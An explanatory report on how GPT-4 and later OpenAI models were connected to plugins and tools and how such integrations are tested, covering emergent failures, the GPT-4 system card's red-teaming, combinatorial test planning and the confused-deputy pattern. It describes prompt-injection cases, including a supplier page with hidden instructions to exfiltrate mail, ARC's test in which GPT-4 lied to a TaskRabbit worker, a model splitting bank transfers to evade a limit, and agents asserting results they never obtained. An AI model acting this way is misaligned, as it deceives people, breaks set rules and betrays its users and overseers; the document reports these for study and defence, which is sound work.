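# Testing plugins and tool integrations for GPT-4 and its successors before release

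## How GPT-4 was connected to tools, and what counts as an emergent failure

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that replies to text with text. OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023 and nine days later announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Safety testers, who until then had mainly needed to read what ChatGPT wrote, now also had to check what it did, which depended on the services the user had switched on. Even if a plugin worked as intended and GPT-4 behaved well in conversation, the two together could still send an email that nobody wanted. Testing tool integrations before release is meant to find such failures before they can do harm. OpenAI did some of this testing before it launched plugins, having people inside and outside the company try to make the system misbehave.

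### From text to action

Out of the box, a language model can only "emit text", as OpenAI's launch post *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) puts it. The text may be a valid instruction, such as a correctly formatted order to a booking system, but another program has to carry it out. A tool here means any function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search, a database query or an email sender.

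The launch post includes a small example, a plugin for managing a to-do list. The maker of such a plugin wrote two files. The manifest gave the plugin one name and description for people ("TODO Manager", "Manages your TODOs!") and another pair for the model (`todo_manager`, "An app for managing a user's TODOs"). It also held a link to the second file, an OpenAPI specification, which is a standard way of listing the requests that a web service accepts. The remaining entries covered login, a logo and a contact address. Suppose a user enables this plugin and types "remind me to buy milk". Then:

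1. ChatGPT's software puts the plugin's documentation into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, along with the user's message.
2. The model writes a call instead of an answer. The call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, here a request to add an item with the text "buy milk".
3. Ordinary software recognises the call and sends the request to the plugin's server. The model itself executes nothing.
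4. The server's reply, perhaps a confirmation with an item number, goes back into the prompt as more text.
5. The model reads the longer prompt and either writes another call or answers the user.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, describes the same loop for its GPT-6 models, with the developer's own application carrying out the third step. The model's statement that milk is on the list is therefore based entirely on the text returned in step four, not on a check of the list itself.

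An agent is a language model that repeats this loop, choosing calls and reading results, until a task is done. Longer tasks produce tool chains, in which a later call depends on what an earlier one returned or changed. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of dependence. In the first, a tool uses another's output directly, as when a download tool takes a web address from a search result. In the second, one tool saves something, such as a file, that another tool opens several steps later. A developer fixes the sequence of calls in a conventional program in advance, but an agent chooses it during the run, so the same request can lead to different calls on different runs.

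The to-do plugin usually shared its prompt with other plugins. Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and the documentation for every enabled plugin went into the same prompt. According to a how-to guide from MIT Sloan, users could enable up to three per session, and ChatGPT decided whether to use any of them. Twelve outside companies supplied the first plugins, enough for 220 different sets of three, and a plugin's maker could not control which two others a user enabled with it. Whatever one plugin returned was also in the model's context when it wrote its next call to another.

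OpenAI still inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, but models from GPT-5.4 onwards can also search for tools that the developer has held back and load them when needed. This keeps the prompt shorter. It also means that the loaded tools can change partway through a task, which gives testers another thing to vary.

### From plugins to apps

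The original plugins lasted about a year. OpenAI released them first to a waitlist and then, from 12 May 2023, as a beta to all subscribers of the paid ChatGPT Plus plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. On 13 June the company gave developers the same mechanism for their own products. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 further trained to recognise when a request needs a function and to write the call in the right format. For example, a request to invite Anya for coffee becomes a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and connections, followed on 6 November 2023, and a store for them opened on 10 January 2024. OpenAI then closed the plugins down in two stages. New installations and new plugin conversations ended on 19 March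 2024, and the last day for existing conversations was 9 April 2024, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on the company's developer forum.

By late 2024 there was a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In October 2025, VentureBeat dated it to nearly a year earlier. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through this protocol to any compatible agent, including agents its developer has never heard of. OpenAI adopted MCP for its successor to plugins. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) records the launch of apps inside ChatGPT on 6 October 2025, and its *Build with the Apps SDK* confirms that the development kit extends MCP. VentureBeat reported that outside developers could submit apps from 17 December 2025.

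On 9 July 2026 OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, bringing back the word "plugin" with a new meaning. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a package that can hold written instructions ("skills"), connected apps or both, and ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when a request seems to call for it. Since 29 September 2026, some plugins can also respond to a change in a connected app by starting a task the user set up earlier, without a new message from the user. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

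### What makes a failure emergent

An emergent failure is a failure of the combined system that does not appear when someone tests the model and each tool separately. Software engineers have long studied the same problem, which they call feature interaction. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They write that complex systems often fail because features that are safe on their own conflict, and that the risk with agents lies less in single tool calls than in how tools, data and context combine. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for parts that developers have validated individually, and traces the idea to 1990s work on mismatched software architectures.

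The definition excludes more familiar failures that come from the tool alone or the model alone. If a weather service returns yesterday's temperature to every caller, a test of the service alone will find the fault. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, it can make that error without any tools. Errors in using a single tool are less clear-cut. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, cites a catalogue of seven recurring errors in tool calls, including invented function names and arguments of the wrong type. A test of the model with that tool will usually catch these. The same synthesis finds that models are fairly good at choosing a function in a single turn, but much weaker when they must track a changing situation over many turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. Tests of single calls are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform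 over a long run.

To locate the fault after a failed run, a developer can repeat the tool calls by hand and give the model the same request with no tools or only one. If the tools work as documented and the model behaves properly, the fault probably lies in the combination. The check isn't conclusive, because the model's choices vary from run to run, and because a faulty tool and an agent that accepts its output unchecked can both contribute to a failure.

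Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a related but broader idea. It defines "tool-space interference" as any case in which reasonable tools make an agent less effective by being present together, including runs that only take longer or cost more. Those runs are worth measuring too, but they don't count as failures here if the agent completes the task.

### Four kinds of emergent failure

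An agent with two similar tools may pick the wrong one. OpenAI's guide mentions a developer who has one search tool for customer records and another for support tickets, and recommends putting such tools into labelled groups. If a manager asks whether a certain customer has complained this month, the agent might search the customer records, find no complaint and answer no, even though the complaint is in the ticket system. Both searches work, so nobody sees an error message. A model with only the ticket search could not have picked the wrong one. Tools from different makers quite often have the same name, which makes the mistake easier to make.

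Harmful content can also pass from one tool to another. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a patch, a small code change that fixes a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a promising result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step suits the request, but together they run code from a stranger's web page on the user's machine.

This can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent then emails the user's coworkers about the change and includes details of the appointment. The calendar returned the correct title and the email tool delivered the message it received, but the agent caused harm by putting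 private information from the calendar into the email.

Prompt injection is the hostile version, in which the model wrongly obeys text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. The loop described above makes this possible because a tool's result enters the same prompt as the user's request, and both are just text. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in June 2023, pointing to a working demonstration in which untrusted tool output led the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world effects. Doshi and colleagues recount a later case on the code-hosting site GitHub, where injected instructions led an agent to read files from a private project and then publish their contents in a public one. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists trusting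 malicious output and combining plausible calls into an unsafe workflow as separate failures. The distinction is useful to a tester because the GitHub leak needed a model that obeyed the planted text, while the bad patch does its damage as soon as the agent runs the file, whether or not the model would have followed any instruction in it.

Failures can also occur when one tool's state doesn't match another's. Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, its own team of cooperating agents, which can reach GitHub through a browser, typed commands in a terminal or GitHub's MCP server. Programmers keep parallel versions of their code in "branches". Switching branches in the browser leaves the terminal on the old branch, so an agent that assumes otherwise may edit the wrong version even though every command succeeds.

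A tool can produce the same confusion by reporting success when nothing has happened, or by returning a wrong value in the right format. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents, treats an error as silent when the output is wrong but fits the expected format and raises no alarm; an out-of-date value is a typical case. Suppose a payment tool returns "refund issued" when no money has moved. The agent emails the customer that the refund is coming and closes the complaint, so the bank's records no longer match the email or the closed ticket. The false message is a fault in the tool, but what the agent does with it is a property of the whole system. Agents often handle bad results poorly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of the runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently asserting something it had never obtained.

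A harmful step that nobody asked for and that a tool makes possible is the hardest failure to foresee from the model and the tool separately. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting payments to get around it. When asked to transfer $2,000, the model without tools refused and cited the limit. With a transfer tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice, though the user had not asked it to split the payment.

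Across 1,500 test cases with two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the rate of attempted or completed violations with tools ranged from zero for Mistral on plain requests to 85% for Llama on requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Both models are far behind current ones. The version without tools could not produce a forbidden transfer, so the experiment compares what the models said with what they did. The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but the results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases in some categories. When the simulated bank blocked forbidden calls, the model answered the same request with a single transfer of $2,000, which is hard to reconcile with the design, since the model saw the same information in both conditions and randomness was switched off. The experiment is decent evidence that refusal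 in conversation does not guarantee restraint with tools, but weak evidence about how often a current agent would split a payment.

### Traces and oracles

To find any of these failures, a tester needs a trace of the run and a way to judge it. The trace records the agent's messages, its tool calls with their arguments, and the results, in order. In the customer-complaint example, the final answer looks fine, and the tester can see that the agent searched the wrong system only by reading the trace.

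The oracle, or judge, is the rule, program, person or other model that decides whether a run failed. In the to-do list example, an oracle that checks the list for milk is better than one that accepts the model's statement that it added it. In the bank example, an oracle that examines each transfer separately would pass both $1,000 payments, so it has to add them up. Doshi and colleagues write two rules for their calendar agent that could serve as oracles. One requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event, which a short program can check from the trace. The other forbids revealing private details to people who are not entitled to them, so someone must first decide which details are private.

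The choice of oracle can change a result substantially. Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on requests that needed some arithmetic first. When the bank blocked forbidden transfers, the model attempted one in 82% of cases. When the bank allowed them and the researchers counted only completed violations, the figure was 41%.

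## What OpenAI reported about testing GPT-4 with tools

OpenAI published two accounts of how it tested GPT-4 with tools before release. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, covers the model's risks and OpenAI's response to them, and describes two such tests. The plugin launch post has one paragraph on attacks involving plugins. Both accounts give a few striking examples and almost no numbers about tools, so they are decent evidence that certain failures were possible but don't reliably show how often they happened.

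### The testers and the versions they tested

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. It eventually recruited more than 50 for red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail. OpenAI started with a guess about where the greatest risks lay, then repeatedly had the experts test those areas and adjusted the model or its safeguards.

The system card covers two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the released version, which had further safety training. The experts worked with early versions and with unfinished versions of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, after testing several similar versions. The final model was better behaved than the earlier ones and also more capable, so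 in both tool tests, a dangerous result from an early version may overstate the risk of the released model, and a reassuring one may understate it.

Most of the experts came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection method probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. OpenAI did not name software testing among the fields, so few of the experts may have been used to looking for faults in how components interact.

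The card's numbers cover only GPT-4's text replies, not its use of tools. OpenAI built automatic tests that tried to provoke hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then had classifiers and people judge the replies. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC set the model up as an agent with code execution as its main tool. The model worked in what OpenAI calls a "simple read-execute-print loop", in which a program ran any code in the model's output and returned the result, and the model then wrote its next step. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies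 of itself.

ARC then investigated whether such a program, running on a rented cloud computer and starting with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

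The versions that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing this alone, but some individual steps worked. In the card's best-known example, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

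The exchange is a good example of a failure that testing either part alone would miss, since the puzzle worked until the model recruited a person to solve it. But OpenAI doesn't give the model's instructions, so readers can't tell how much of the plan or the deception came from the model. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts.

ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks, and it did not have the final version. OpenAI wrote that the final model had a longer context, so it could take in more text at once, and was better at solving problems. Both differences were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions, so the negative result was already somewhat out of date at release. OpenAI called for further experiments on the deployed model, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about it. Another reason for caution,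 which the card doesn't discuss in connection with ARC, is that a long task fails if any one part fails. That part may be the surrounding program, which a developer can improve without changing the model.

### The chemistry test

In the second tool test, a red teamer gave GPT-4 tools to search, to modify compounds and to buy them. Starting from a benign leukaemia drug, the tester and the model chained these tools and found an alternative compound that was available to buy. OpenAI wrote that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

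The danger comes from the sequence of steps, as with the bad patch that Wu and colleagues describe. To catch it, an oracle would have to account for what the final compound could do, and perhaps why the user wanted it.

The test shows little more than that the chain could work. OpenAI chose its examples by hand to illustrate particular concerns, and the printed run comes from GPT-4-early. The card doesn't say how many attempts failed, and it reports no repeat with GPT-4-launch. It also has no comparison with a chemist using the same tools without GPT-4, so it's hard to know how much the model added. Comparing this success with ARC's negative result doesn't show that good specialist tools matter more than the model, because the two tests had different goals and probably different amounts of human help.

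### OpenAI's advice to other developers

The card ends with advice that OpenAI said it was also following. One recommendation is that safety assessments should cover emergent risks, because developers should expect "emergent capabilities and complex interactions to pose novel safety issues". By "emergent", OpenAI mostly meant abilities that appear as models become more powerful, such as long-term planning. Failures that appear only when parts are combined are a different kind of risk, but "complex interactions" covers them too.

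OpenAI was more explicit in its discussion of tools, where it called for adversarial testing "in context", because people use models alongside other tools, organisations and incentives. In one of its examples, which involves no tool calls, several banks ask GPT-4 about risks in the economy. Each bank's use of the model is sensible, but they may all act on similar answers and create a shared risk that did not exist before.

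The GPT-4 system card recommends that evaluations target specific dangerous abilities, as ARC's did, and also be open-ended enough to find risks that nobody foresaw. It also advises developers to allow for sudden gains in what an existing model can do, for example from fine-tuning or from prompting it to reason step by step. This advice is sound, but it lists what to cover without giving a procedure. A developer with 20 tools would not learn from the card which combinations to try first or when to stop.

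### The plugin attacks of March 2023

Before launching plugins, OpenAI ran red-teaming exercises with its own staff and outside collaborators. The testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out elaborate prompt injections, send spam or fraudulent emails, get around ChatGPT's safety rules, and misuse the information they received. The launch post covers these problems in one sentence and gives no examples.

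These problems are probably not all emergent failures. The damage from a prompt injection depends on which other tools the model can use. Fraudulent email needs a model to write the message and a tool to send it. Misuse of information is partly a simpler problem of dishonest plugin makers, although the model determines how much information they receive. The remaining problem, which OpenAI described as "bypass safety restrictions", is too vague to classify. It could mean that a plugin returned material ChatGPT would have refused to write, or that the plugin carried out a forbidden action.

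OpenAI restricted the two plugins that it ran itself. Its web browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, and could not submit forms. This ruled out most orders, bookings and posts. The browser also ran in a service isolated from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI wrote that the GET limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. One remaining risk is that a web address can carry data. If a malicious page gets a model to open an address that contains the user's private text, whoever runs the site at that address can read the text in the server's records.

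The other plugin, a code interpreter, ran the model's Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Each session had limits on time and resources. The code also had no internet access. OpenAI accepted that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The third safeguard was gradual access, starting with a small number of developers and ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI said the red teamers' findings had informed this decision, as well as its measures to restrict risky plugin behaviour and show users when a plugin was operating. A slow rollout limits the harm from anything the testers missed, but it also means that part of the testing happens after release, with real users and their accounts.

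OpenAI's limits on its browser and interpreter did not restrict plugins from other companies, some of which were designed to act in other services. If a user enabled one outside plugin that read web pages and another that sent messages, the model could read an instruction on a hostile page through the first and carry it out through the second.

### What OpenAI did not publish

The launch post does not give the number of testers or tests, the failure rates, or the plugins and combinations tested. The most serious gap is that it doesn't report whether anyone repeated the attacks once the safeguards were in place, so readers can judge the safeguards only by OpenAI's description of them.

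The missing counts matter because testing every pair of plugins takes many runs. The twelve outside plugins made 66 possible pairs. If a pair fails in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Testing all 66 pairs this way would take nearly 20,000 runs for a single type of request. A skilled attacker can find some failure much faster by choosing where to look. But a few successful attacks reveal little about the pairs nobody tried, and OpenAI did not publish enough for outsiders to work out which pairs those were.

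### How OpenAI vets plugins and apps today

The published rules are now much more specific. When OpenAI opened submissions for ChatGPT apps in December 2025, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would review every outside app before listing it. Under the current procedure, described in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the maker of a plugin with an MCP connection supplies a test account with sample data, a video, and eight test cases. The five positive cases each include a prompt, the tools the model should call, and the expected result. The three negative cases contain requests the plugin should not act on. For a sample note-taking plugin, OpenAI's negative cases are requests to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes, and show notes from a workspace the user can't access.

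Automated checks look for problems in the plugin's descriptions, written instructions and tools. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company may use automated scans or manual reviews, and a test case that gives the wrong result is a common reason for rejection. In separate advice on testing a complete plugin, OpenAI recommends indirect requests and follow-ups that depend on an earlier result, which would test short chains of tool calls. But the plugin's maker chooses the eight test cases, and none has to involve a second plugin.

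OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address interactions between tools mainly by banning plugin makers from creating them. Each tool must work independently and may not tell the model to call another company's plugin. Descriptions may not steer the model towards or away from competitors, and tools may not have hidden side effects. These rules should prevent some deliberate interference, but they don't stop the model from badly combining tools that follow them. In Doshi and colleagues' medical appointment example, the calendar and email tools could both comply with every rule.

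The guidelines also require each tool to have a label showing whether it only reads data or can change something. ChatGPT uses this label to decide whether to ask the user for permission. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a guide to connecting and testing MCP servers, explains that a tool without a read-only label counts as a write tool, and that write actions need confirmation by default. A mislabeled tool can bypass this confirmation. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* warns that a write action can occur even when the server has marked it as read-only. Users can also have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, so later calls to that tool run without confirmation.

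A plugin can change after it is approved. OpenAI scans published MCP servers daily and holds back new or changed tool definitions until they pass automated checks. However, OpenAI explains that it keeps a copy of the definition but not of the program behind it, and changes to the program take effect before a scan can discover them. A tool can therefore keep its approved description but return something different, and another plugin that worked well with it may no longer do so.

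Custom MCP servers, which organisations and individual subscribers can connect, get less scrutiny. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company "does not vet or certify" custom MCP apps. OpenAI's protections work mainly while the app is in use, and include screening the server's prompts, blocking known malicious domains, monitoring tool calls and asking users to confirm write actions. The paper describes this confirmation as always required, but elsewhere lists settings under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions, or allows broader use.

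Administrators can also set fixed limits on what the model may send to a tool. For example, an email tool might accept only company addresses. This is a strong defence against some combinations because it blocks outside recipients no matter which tool supplied the bad instruction. It would not have stopped the email about the medical appointment, since the coworkers were inside the company. OpenAI also advises organisations to try apps with a pilot group first, and to have people with different access rights run the same prompts to check that each person sees only what they should.

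OpenAI's MCP server guide gives the clearest account of the interaction risk. It describes an attack that arrives through one connection, such as email, and tricks ChatGPT into fetching sensitive data and sending it to the attacker through a customer support system. The attack could work even if everything in the support system's server were safe and trusted. The guide suggests limiting who has access to sensitive servers and having users review write actions carefully. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, and to give their testers good attack prompts to help find weak spots early.

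None of these rules describes a test that OpenAI runs on several plugins together. A company that connects its own servers can run such a test because it knows which tools its staff use. The maker of a public plugin still has to guess what else the user has installed, much as in 2023.

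## What can be worked out before any test is run

Before running any tests, a company that knows which tools its staff use can calculate how many combinations of them there are and how many runs each combination needs. The total is usually more runs than it can carry out. The company can then trace how data could move between the tools to help decide which combinations to test first.

### Counting the combinations

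A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each tool can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each tool can be on or off, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. An organisation with 1,000 tools would need 499,500 runs just to test each pair once.

These counts ignore the order of calls, which matters for an agent. Searching a mailbox and then opening a web address can leak a message, but opening the address first can't if the agent makes no further calls after the search. Twenty tools make 380 ordered pairs. If the agent can use a tool more than once, there are 3.2 million possible chains of five calls (20^5), before the tester varies the request or the data.

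### Covering many pairs at once

Software testers had this problem long before language models, and they dealt with it by testing many pairs in the same run. A covering array is a table with one column for each setting and one row for each test. In a pairwise array, every combination of values for any two columns appears in at least one row. For any two tools, at least one row has both on, one has both off, and one has each tool on without the other.

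Twenty tools need only eight rows. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that is easy to check by hand:

1. Turn every tool off in the first row.
2. Give each tool a different set of four rows from the remaining seven, and turn it on in those rows. There are 35 such sets, enough for 35 tools.

Each tool is on in a different set of four of the last seven rows. Any two such sets must overlap, so any two tools are on together in at least one row. Because the sets are different but equal in size, each tool is also on in a row where the other is off. Both are off in the first row. Seven rows in total would be enough for only 15 tools, but 14 are enough for 1,000. Covering triples takes more rows, and 12 tools already need 15.

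If the tester spreads the tools evenly, each of the seven non-empty configurations turns on about 11 of the 20 tools. When a run fails, the tester still has to find which tools caused it. A third tool can also hide a failure by giving the agent a better option.

A bigger limitation is that the array only makes tools available, and the agent may not call them. Availability is enough to find an agent that picks the wrong one of two similar tools, since that mistake can happen just because both are present. To find a leak from a calendar into an email, the tester also needs a request that makes the agent use both. Even then, a call may not test the tool much. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes ways to check that a change has not broken an agent, measures the share of available tools that the tests call, but warns that this measure counts a tool called once with trivial input the same as one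 tried with many different inputs.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Testing pairs of settings is a good strategy if one or two settings are enough to trigger most failures, which is roughly true in ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, a single setting was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, while combinations of up to two accounted for 93% and up to three for 98%. The 2004 paper also reviewed studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server, and found no failure that needed more than six settings. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same maximum for all or nearly all failures across thousands of reports.

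This is good evidence, but it probably understates complicated failures. Users and testers rarely trigger a fault that needs eight conditions, so it is less likely to reach a bug database. The medical study could also count the conditions in only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked detail. Pairwise testing also leaves a gap even in ordinary software. NIST warns that it may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise testing found only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

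The analogy with agents is even weaker. Kuhn and colleagues limited their conclusion to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take a small set of values. Agents with tools usually meet neither condition, since the order of tool calls can make a chain of them harmful and much of the input is free text. A tester can sort emails into classes, such as "from a colleague" and "from a stranger", and try one from each, but changing one sentence in an email may decide whether the model follows a planted instruction, even if the email stays in the same class.

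The other difficulty is that chance affects the results, so an agent may handle a request correctly four times and fail on the fifth. Testing pairs is still a reasonable place to start, but nobody should expect it to catch 93% of an agent's failures.

### How many runs are enough

If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The calculation for the 2023 plugin pairs is one case of this formula.

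The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. After n runs without a failure, the tester can find the failure rate p at which that result would have had only a 5% chance by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

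| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | about 6% |
| 100 | 63% | about 3% |
| 300 | 95% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 0.3% |

Giving each of the 190 pairs 300 runs takes 57,000 runs for a single type of request. If every pair had a failure that occurred in 1% of runs, about nine pairs would still pass all 300. The tester would need about 820 runs per pair, or roughly 156,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of catching every failure. Even 1,000 clean runs are compatible with 300 failures a day in a product that handles 100,000 tasks a day.

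A covering array of eight configurations takes only 2,400 runs, at 300 runs each, if the agent uses every available pair in nearly every run. If it uses a given pair in one run out of 20, a failure that occurs in 1% of those uses appears in one run out of 2,000. The tester then needs about 6,000 runs of each configuration, or 48,000 in total, which eliminates most of the saving in runs.

The calculation also depends on what the tester repeats. Running one prompt 300 times measures only that prompt's failure rate. With randomness switched off, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, repeats add very little. The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker could succeed, because an attacker will look for the wording that works best.

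### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Developers can't certify each tool separately and then combine them freely, because tools that work correctly alone can interact badly. This problem isn't specific to language models. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example from ordinary email. Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his address, and he has an automatic reply set up for when he is on holiday. When Alice writes back, her message reaches his real mailbox, and the automatic reply goes out from his real address. Alice learns who he is, even though both features worked as intended. Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful, so developers can't simply forbid features from affecting one another.

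Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a very small model to prove that components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. The model contains abilities and rules, and a rule produces a new ability only when all its ingredients are present. Suppose one agent can read private mail, another can write to outsiders, and a rule makes the two together produce a leak. The agents can then leak mail only in combination. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about combined privileges for decades. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same argument for skills, which are packages of instructions or abilities that developers add to an agent. Checking each skill alone misses the danger that comes from combining them.

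Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6% of the records. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method, but the finding is plausible because many ordinary tasks need two earlier results at once. The figure does not measure how many of the combinations were harmful.

Both papers also prove that every part of a safe combination is safe. In Spera's model, testing the full set of tools therefore covers all the smaller sets, because removing an ability can never create a new one. With real agents, smaller sets need their own tests, because removing a tool can change how the agent uses the others. For example, if a developer removes the tool that asks the user for approval, the agent may send an email without asking.

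Older work on confidentiality suggests that the agent loop makes it harder to keep data secret. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied formal systems that ran side by side, passed output down a line, or fed output back to each other. The security properties generally held in the first two arrangements but not under feedback. An agent resembles the feedback case, because each tool result returns to the prompt that produces the next call. Strict separation of secret and public activity did hold under feedback, which is a reason to keep private data and public tools in separate agents. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, similarly found that two programs can each meet a condition that practical security tools enforce and still be insecure when they run together.

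### The confused deputy

Many of the dangerous combinations follow a pattern known as the confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

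The compiler was acting for two parties and couldn't separate their permissions. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but Hardy concludes that it "became wrong" when they added the permission. His solution was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output using the user's own reference, which gave no access to the billing file.

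A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model predicts its next word from everything in the prompt. This makes prompt injection harder to fix than SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, and limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model.

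### Tracing data through three tools

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI. The method has four stages. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies how each control action could be unsafe, and works out what could cause this. Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents by listing the people an agent affects, asking what each person values, and deriving a possible loss from each value.

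An assistant might have a web reader, a mailbox search and an email sender. The user doesn't want it to expose private mail to strangers or send messages that can't be taken back. The next step is to list each tool's inputs, possible actions and outputs.

| Tool | Input | Power | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | An address | Contacts any website | Text that anyone may have written |
| Mailbox search | A search phrase | Reads all stored mail | Private text, some of it from strangers |
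| Email sender | Recipient and message | Sends mail permanently | A confirmation |

Untrusted text can enter through the web reader or the mailbox. Private data comes from the mailbox. It can leave through the sender, but also through the web reader, because a web address can carry text. Every pair therefore has a dangerous path:

- With the web reader and the sender, a hostile page can get the agent to send fraudulent email in the user's name.
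- With the mailbox and the sender, a stranger's email can get the agent to forward other messages.
- With the mailbox and the web reader, a stranger's email can get the agent to open an address that contains a password reset code from another message. Both tools appear only to read.

If an assistant can read web pages, search the user's mailbox and send data out, an attacker can steal mail without emailing the user. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read a supplier's page and check whether the company has paid the latest invoice. The page has hidden instructions to send the attacker any message containing the word "password". The assistant follows them, searching the mailbox and sending what it finds. The page's author had no right to read or send the user's mail, but the assistant did, which makes it a confused deputy.

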